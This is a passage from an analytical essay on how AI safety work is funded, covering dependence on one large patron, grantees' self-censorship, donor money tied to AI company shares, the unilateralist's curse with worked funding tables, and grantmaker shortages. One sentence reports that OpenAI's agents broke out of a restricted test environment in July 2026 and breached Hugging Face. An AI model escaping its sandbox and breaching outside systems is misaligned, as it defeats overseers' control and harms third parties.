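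Such failures cost the field far less money. The Long-Term Future Fund's annual giving fell by roughly $4 million to $5 million, and BlueDot alone has given away about twice that in 2026. But BlueDot draws on Coefficient's money, so replacing a small independent fund's grants with BlueDot's made the field a little more dependent on its largest patron.

### What a gap in funding does to people

A funding delay can do lasting damage. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) uses tax and employment records to track the staff of American university laboratories whose main NIH grant lapsed for more than 30 days before renewal. In laboratories with only one such grant, a lapse made staff 3 percentage points (40%) more likely to stop working in the United States. About half of those people seem to have left the country permanently, and they became 90% less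 likely to publish in a given year. Staff who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued. The losses were heaviest among trainees and other junior staff.

These laboratories faced delays rather than final refusals, and their universities could cover some of the costs. A small AI safety nonprofit has no parent institution to do this, but its researchers can probably find well-paid work more easily than a biology postdoc can. Many would go to an AI company, where the field would still benefit from their skills but they would no longer be independent.

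An earlier study, *Science, Interrupted* (Tham, 2023), found that delays reduced laboratories' activity and that having other grants lessened the effect. This supports spreading the risk, but those other grants could also come from NIH, so two grants with different end dates can give a researcher some protection even if one patron pays for both. A dominant funder could do less harm by staggering its grants, giving a year's notice and paying for a few months of reserves. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organisations time to plan when it stopped funding them.

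### Do grantees hold their tongues?

Habryka has also argued that Open Philanthropy's concern for its reputation, and Moskovitz's, limits what people in the field can say. In his account, grantees had to be people who would not say weird or controversial things or strain Moskovitz's relationships. Nobody had to state this explicitly, and people who did not pick up on it got less money.

Habryka called parts of this speculation. He said that criticising OpenAI had become fairly safe, because Open Philanthropy had already fallen out with it over the brief removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. He said that criticising Anthropic was slightly risky, especially for anyone who said that it should stop what it was doing.

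Another commenter, who was more relaxed about diplomacy, reported seeing Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risks bluntly to policymakers, but thought some of this gatekeeping might have prevented harm.

Muehlhauser replied with about thirty links, gathered by a colleague, to public criticism of AI companies by Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees. Some grantees had graded the companies' safety practices for the Future of Life Institute, and others had signed an open letter calling for AI companies' employees to be free to warn the public of dangers. Muehlhauser called the list a convenience sample, and withdrew two examples after it emerged that Open Philanthropy had never funded the journalists involved.

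The list disproves any claim that grantees never criticise AI companies. It is much weaker evidence against what Habryka wrote, which was mostly about odd opinions, right-of-centre politics and calls for Anthropic to stop. The list also can't show what other people kept to themselves.

Later events partly support each side. Habryka had guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that Redwood Research could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, but Redwood received $36.6 million in November 2025 and has since been promised more than $70 million. On the other hand, Good Ventures' decision to consider more right-of-centre policy work makes sense only if it had been turning such work away. Moskovitz, relying on Habryka's description of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions" and said he had not intended one.

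Other patrons also react to what people say. In October 2026, SFF publicly withdrew a recommended grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth over public statements it found objectionable, although it had already paid out an earlier Speculation Grant. More patrons would give outspoken people more places to apply, but each patron will have its own limits.

Nearly all the evidence here is testimony from people with a grievance or a reputation to protect. An anonymous survey, run by someone who makes no grants, would be better. It could ask grantees whether in the past year they had dropped a project, softened a statement or stayed silent for fear of a funder, and which funder it was. Asking university researchers the same questions would show how much of the caution is ordinary professional politeness.

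### Money that follows the AI companies

New patrons would reduce dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna, but much of the new money comes from shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff held about $370 billion meant for philanthropy. A 10% annual payout would be $37 billion.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that as shares in AI companies become a larger source of the donations Redwood Research depends on, the budget for examining those companies will rise and fall with their value. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, to investigate after its agents broke out of a restricted test environment in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

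Even if the shares halved in value, the yearly giving in Ransohoff's estimate would still be about $18.5 billion, and a tenth of that would match everything the thirteen funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. A sudden fall after a rapid rise is the greater danger. That happened in 2022, when people left jobs to start projects, counting on FTX's money, and then had to compete for the funding that remained.

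Having several funders also protects a group much less if a single crash could make them all leave. In the earlier example, each of the group's four funders has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If half of that risk is a crash in AI shares that would make all four leave together, the group's chance of losing all its funding that year rises from one in 10,000 to one in 20.

The donors' preferences may matter more than their share prices. Some people in the field expect money from Anthropic's staff to favour technical research over campaigns to slow AI down. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI safety, and researchers have no way to apply to the foundation. The foundation also hired a senior grantmaker from Coefficient. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger said that the two organisations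 compare notes. He also said "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", though Semafor described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives.

Owning shares in an AI company doesn't determine how a patron will behave. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic and has also funded groups that want to slow AI development, including the Center for AI Policy.

Some funders limit whose money they accept. Astralis takes none from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy, and no single donor dominates its funding. As Manifund describes the rule, Astralis can still accept money from investors who merely own shares in the companies, so the rule protects it better against pressure from those companies than against a crash in their value. The rule also shuts Astralis off from the largest new source of money in the field.

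On 22 October 2026, Coefficient announced a narrower rule for the investments it sometimes makes to support AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it and Good Ventures will now give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, so that Coefficient gains nothing from companies its policy grants might affect. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The rule doesn't cover the wealth of the outside donors Coefficient advises, some of whom may well own AI shares.

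Researchers can also protect themselves by refusing a dominant funder's money, but this may leave less funding for others. Habryka wrote that METR and the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. He thought they took so much of the money from other funders that groups Open Philanthropy would not fund had less to draw on.

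The more common approach is to take money from many funders. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems fail, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 and planned to double its team of 15 researchers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, a research centre at Georgetown University and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. It presents this variety as a way to withstand changes in funding and keep FAR.AI's research independent.

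FAR.AI did not publish how much each funder gave, but Coefficient probably supplied well over half unless there was another large donor. SFF's largest grant that year was only about $2 million, Schmidt Sciences' grants averaged about $370,000, and the AI Safety Fund was small too. If Coefficient left, FAR.AI could not keep 30 researchers, but its other funders already knew its work and might pay for a smaller team.

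## Harmful grants, duplicated work and the cost of running many funders

FAR.AI's five funders give it some protection if one leaves. But each extra funder is another possible backer for a harmful project, and another organisation with its own staff, forms and legal bills.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England for hunting. Many other people could have done this and had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate a general problem. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, and that person has probably overestimated the benefits. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016)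 compares this to auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Bostrom and colleagues model each person's estimate of a project's value as its true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, one person has a 16% chance of mistaking the project for a good one. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

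Suppose each funder independently has a 5% chance of backing a harmful project and a 60% chance of rejecting a good one. With n funders, a harmful project gets funded with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, and a good one goes unfunded with probability 0.6ⁿ.

| Funders | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 5 | 23% | 8% |
| 15 | 54% | under 0.1% |

Whether more funders help therefore depends on how common harmful projects are and how much damage they do. Suppose that out of ten proposals, nine are good and worth 1 each, and the tenth is harmful. The next table shows the expected net value of the projects that get funded.

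| Damage done by the harmful project | 1 funder | 5 funders | 15 funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 1.5 | −7.1 |

The best number of funders is ten if a harmful project does as much damage as a good one does good, five if the damage is ten times as large, and two if it is thirty times as large. So people who disagree about how many funders the field should have may be disagreeing about how much harm a bad AI safety project can do.

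The example assumes that a funder is equally likely to miss the danger however bad the project is. In the model by Bostrom and colleagues, worse projects are easier to recognise, so fifteen people have a 54% chance of letting through a project 1.6 standard deviations below zero but only a 2% chance at three standard deviations. The curse would then mostly let through mildly bad projects. That is less reassuring for work such as a lobbying campaign that could either win a safety law or turn politicians against the whole subject, because the errors in judging it may be as large as the stakes.

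Small budgets also limit the damage, since a regrantor with $50,000 can't launch a harmful organisation that needs $20 million. But some harmful acts, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, cost almost nothing.

Both effects are weaker when funders think alike. If fifteen funders share one verdict on half of the proposals and judge the other half independently, harmful projects get money 29% of the time instead of 54%. But good projects go unfunded 30% of the time instead of almost never.

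The historical evidence for the curse is weaker than the mathematical argument for it. Besides Austin's rabbits, Bostrom and colleagues describe how the magazine the *Progressive* published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the 1970s, and how the physicist Joseph Rotblat's decision to share his work started Britain's atomic bomb project. They admit that it may be too soon to say whether either decision was a mistake. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone from acting.

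### Sharing information, deferring and vetoing

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel out the unilateralist's curse. They suggest several ways to do this, starting with sharing data and arguments in the hope of settling the disagreement. Lightcone Commons does much of this by giving funders all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. Sharing can fail when people still disagree after a full discussion, or when the information itself is dangerous.

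Funders can also allow for the curse without talking to anyone. Each can ask whether the project would still look worthwhile if they were the only one in favour. In one example, the true values of projects and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, they should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people can each act alone, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54. With four people, each should require at least 1.

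A funder who tries this has to guess how many others have considered the project and why they turned it down. Guessing is hard in AI safety because Coefficient sometimes declines to fund groups it likes.

A funder can also defer to the group despite disagreeing, for instance by accepting a majority vote. This almost eliminates harmful grants in the example above, but also blocks good ones. If each of fifteen funders rejects a good project 60% of the time, the majority rejects it 79% of the time, which is worse than with a single funder.

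A milder rule would require two funders to approve a project. With fifteen independent funders, harmful projects would get money 17% of the time instead of 54%, and good ones would go unfunded only 0.5% of the time. The net values in the second table would be 8.8, 7.2 and 3.8, higher in each case than with any number of funders acting alone. If the funders reach the same verdict on half of the proposals, the rule still cuts the share of harmful projects funded from 29% to 11% and leaves the share of good projects missed at about 30%. SFF's matching pledges work a little like this, because a group gets the money only if someone else pays too.

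Requiring a second opinion delays grants and leaves some projects unfunded because only one person understands them. A six-month salary for a student hardly needs a second opinion, so funders could require one only for projects that might do serious harm.

Giving every funder a veto makes it too easy to block good projects. Bostrom and colleagues point to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution that the rest support. If nine advisers each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, and one objection were enough to stop it, the project would be blocked 61% of the time. Funders on Lightcone Commons cannot block each other's grants. Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to be able to criticise each other's plans and still share the cost of projects they both like. The platform may refuse to send a grant through its own nonprofit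 or company, but the funder can then pay the recipient directly.

### What went wrong at SFF in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tried to add a check on harmful grants in its 2026 round. The Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the fund, takes responsibility for the effects of grants it helps to arrange and can refuse to arrange them. According to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the company invited organisations it trusted to review 30 to 35 proposals, about a sixth of those in the round. Each organisation could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain.

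Nine organisations took part, and four agreed to be named:

- the Center for AI Safety
- the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley
- FAR.AI
- the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank

The panel's opinions do not bind the company, but early messages to evaluators and Speculators described the panel as a body that voted on grants and could veto them. Ethan Ashkie, the company's chief executive, called this a miscommunication and took responsibility for it. In a September update that Manifund quotes, he said the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. It also meant that the company did not arrange some grants that evaluators had recommended.

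In one pooled scheme with two patrons and twelve evaluators, a single organisation could still stop a grant. The company has said it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. It has not published a list of the grants it refused, so outsiders can't tell whether it prevented harm or blocked good but unpopular projects. The patrons withdrew John Wentworth's grant in a separate decision after the round.

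Panel members may also be judging rivals for the same money, because they work in the same areas as the applicants and the company chose them from groups it had previously recommended for funding or worked with. The company tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative, but shows individual answers only to its own staff and the patrons. This lets members speak freely but prevents evaluators from noticing a conflict of interest. The company expects to refuse more grants and consult the panel more often if AI causes more disorder.

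### Applicants' and reviewers' time

One of the 2026 evaluators described the workload in *SFF is very suboptimal*. SFF had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. One task was to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour, about 20 seconds each, and score them from 0 to 4. The evaluator thought they had read no application in full, because the forms were so long, and said colleagues often relied on AI summaries. Another evaluator from the round endorsed the whole critique. The company replied that evaluators only had to form opinions on 50 proposals, and that there were about 200 proposals that year, up from about 120 in 2025.

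SFF's evaluators' time cost little compared with the grants. Even if all twelve had worked 90 hours, three times the official figure, they would have spent 1,080 hours in total. At $100 an hour, that is $108,000, or 0.2% of the $63.13 million they recommended. Those hours would still allow only about five per proposal, so the evaluators probably spent too little time.

Applicants' time costs more, because most applicants get nothing. The grantmaking.ai round drew 17.6 applications for each grant, and the grants averaged about $30,000. If an application takes one hour of time worth $50, applicants' time costs about $900 per grant, or 3% of the grant's value. If it takes ten hours, the cost rises to 29%.

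Now suppose that five funders share the same $1 million, each with its own ten-hour form, and everyone applies to all five. The applicants would spend time worth $1.45 million, which is more than the funders give away. With one shared form, the cost stays at 29% of the money given away. This is the best argument for Lightcone Commons's shared applications, and it applies even if the funders decide separately.

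Some of the new funders keep their forms short. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a joint call from Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. It promised an initial application that would take under an hour and a final decision within eight weeks. SFF's critic thought the fund's much longer form put off promising projects. The company answered that a shorter form would attract careless applications, which would compete with good ones for evaluators' attention. Both could be right, and an early screening question might solve the company's problem with less work than a long form.

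### Fees and paying for the same thing

Lightcone Commons charges 5% on top of each grant, with 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators. On a first round of $45 million, that comes to at most $2.25 million, because large funders pay less and the Long-Term Future Fund paid nothing. The fifteen evaluators would receive an average of up to $60,000 each. An evaluator's fee depends on how much money funders entrust to them, so it rewards evaluators whom funders find persuasive, whether or not their grants turn out well.

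Two funders can also pay for the same work without knowing it. The money is rarely lost, since most groups would put the excess into their reserves or next year's budget, but it would have done more good elsewhere. The critic of SFF complained that its evaluators gave too little thought to how long applicants' money would last and whether Good Ventures would have funded them anyway. If it would have, SFF's grant mainly frees Good Ventures to fund its next-best project. Coefficient estimates that outside donors can find grants 2 to 5 times as good as that project. If so, a donor who duplicates its grants loses 50% to 80% of the good their money could have done.

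Lightcone Commons' software avoids this among the platform's own funders by splitting the cost between them. But Coefficient makes most of its grants outside the platform, so other funders still have to ask it what it plans to fund.

### Dollars per staff member

If many small funders are inefficient, they should need more staff to give away the same money. The table divides what each funder expects to give in 2026 by Manifund's estimate of its full-time AI safety staff.

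| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Dollars per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250M | 3 | $83M |
| AISTOF | $40M | 1 | $40M |
| Lightcone Commons | $45M | 2 | $23M |
| Coefficient Giving | $1B | 75 | $13M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200M | 18 | $11M |
| BlueDot Impact | $11M | 1 | $11M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20M | 2 | $10M |
| Macroscopic | $100M | 11 | $9M |
| Astralis Foundation | $100M | 12 | $8M |
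| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64M | 10 | $6M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | about $10M | 2 | $5M |
| Manifund | $8M | 2 | $4M |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4M | 1 | $4M |
| **All thirteen** | **about $1.85B** | **140** | **$13M** |

The twelve funders other than Coefficient also average $13 million per staff member. Without the OpenAI Foundation, whose team was still small in August and whose $250 million is uncertain, that average falls to just under $10 million. So Coefficient is somewhat more productive by this measure than most smaller funders.

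The comparison is rough. Only 43 of Coefficient's 75 are grantmakers, and the other 32 are Manifund's estimate of AI safety's share of Coefficient's support staff. The comparison leaves out SFF's twelve evaluators, though at 90 hours each they would add only about half a full-time person. It also omits SFF's 40 Speculators and Lightcone Commons' fifteen evaluators, whose hours nobody has published.

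Coefficient's staff look for missing organisations and recruit founders, while Manifund's two staff run a website on which other people choose the grants. Coefficient handles far fewer grants per person, but they are much larger. A high ratio isn't necessarily good, since a funder can raise it by checking grants less carefully.

Funders can afford to give away less money per employee. If an employee costs $250,000 a year in salary, office and administration, staff costs are about 2% of giving at Coefficient and 6% at Manifund. If every funder gave away as little per employee as Manifund, distributing $1.85 billion would take about 460 people instead of 140. The extra 320 would cost $80 million, or a little over 4% of the money given. Finding 320 more people who can judge AI safety work would be harder than paying them.

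### Whether the field is short of grantmakers

Muehlhauser thinks the field lacks grantmakers more than money, and 80,000 Hours agrees that there "simply aren't enough grantmakers". Each grantmaker now handles an average of $13 million a year, so distributing another $1 billion a year would take about 75 more grantmakers, a 50% increase.

Before Open Philanthropy changed its name, Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants there, wrote that it had been short of grantmakers, partly because they were hard to hire, and that this had held back its work in that area for a year or two. But Favaloro added that when the team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for money. If that is still true, hiring more people to read applications would not help much, though it might help to hire people who can persuade others to start projects.

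SFF's experience suggests that a funder can give away more money without adding evaluators. It had twelve evaluators in both 2025 and 2026, yet the total they recommended nearly doubled, and the average grant grew from about $390,000 to $549,000. A funder can always do this by making larger grants, but if returns diminish, the extra money does less good, and small projects still wait for review.

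Funders desperate for grantmakers would probably advertise for them, but Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles in mid-October. Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis listed none at the start of November, though all four accepted general expressions of interest. The OpenAI Foundation was advertising 15 jobs, including one for a grantmaker on AI model safety. Perhaps the others had just finished hiring, or they recruit through people they already know. They may be short of people they trust, which more money for salaries would not quickly fix.

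New funders can make that shortage worse by hiring from existing ones. Besides its senior grantmaker from Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation hired Michael Belinsky, who had led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, in July 2026. Schmidt Sciences had three open calls for AI safety research that year and had promised decisions on two of them by the end of summer. By 1 November it had announced no decisions, and its website listed no successor. Belinsky's departure may not be the reason for the delay, but losing a leader would hurt a programme of about two people.

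Such a move can still be good for the field if the new employer has more money per grantmaker. By Manifund's figures, the OpenAI Foundation has about eight times as much per grantmaker as Schmidt Sciences. But the move hurts researchers who had applied to Schmidt Sciences, and they can't apply to the OpenAI Foundation instead.

Lightcone Commons has fifteen evaluators, but it adds less new judgement than fifteen new grantmakers would. At least six had already chosen grants elsewhere: Soares, Mowshowitz, Alexander, Habryka, Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, and Lundin of the Transformative AI Fund. But most evaluators do the work part-time, so their hours come partly from research, writing or leisure, not only from other funds. Some newer patrons do bring in people from outside. AISTOF's founder came from finance, Jan Beckers is a technology investor, and Stuart Buck, a Lightcone Commons evaluator,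 runs the Good Science Project.

Foreign aid offers the closest measured parallel, because poor countries often deal with dozens of donors at once. In 2007 the economists Stephen Knack and Aminur Rahman modelled donors who hire a government's best officials to run their own projects. A donor that provides most of a country's aid has a reason to hold back, because its other projects suffer when the government loses good staff. A donor with a small share bears little of that harm. Knack and Rahman also compared aid-receiving countries from 1982 to 2001 and found that the quality of the civil service declined more where aid was split among many small donors. A small AI safety fund has much the same incentive to hire a foundation's best grantmaker, since the delays affect the foundation's applicants rather than its own.

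Splitting aid among donors does not always do harm. Sebastian Ziaja, a political scientist, found in 2020 that countries became more democratic when their aid for democracy came from a wider range of donors. Ziaja argues this is because several donors give local people a choice, whereas a dominant donor tends to impose a single model.

Both studies compare countries that differ in many other ways, and neither measured research. The harm that Knack and Rahman found also depends partly on all the donors drawing on one government, and AI safety has no such central body to overburden. Its grantees are separate organisations that mostly deal with a few funders each. But AI safety, like foreign aid, has a small pool of skilled people, so the number of new funders it can absorb depends on how many of those funders train their own grantmakers.
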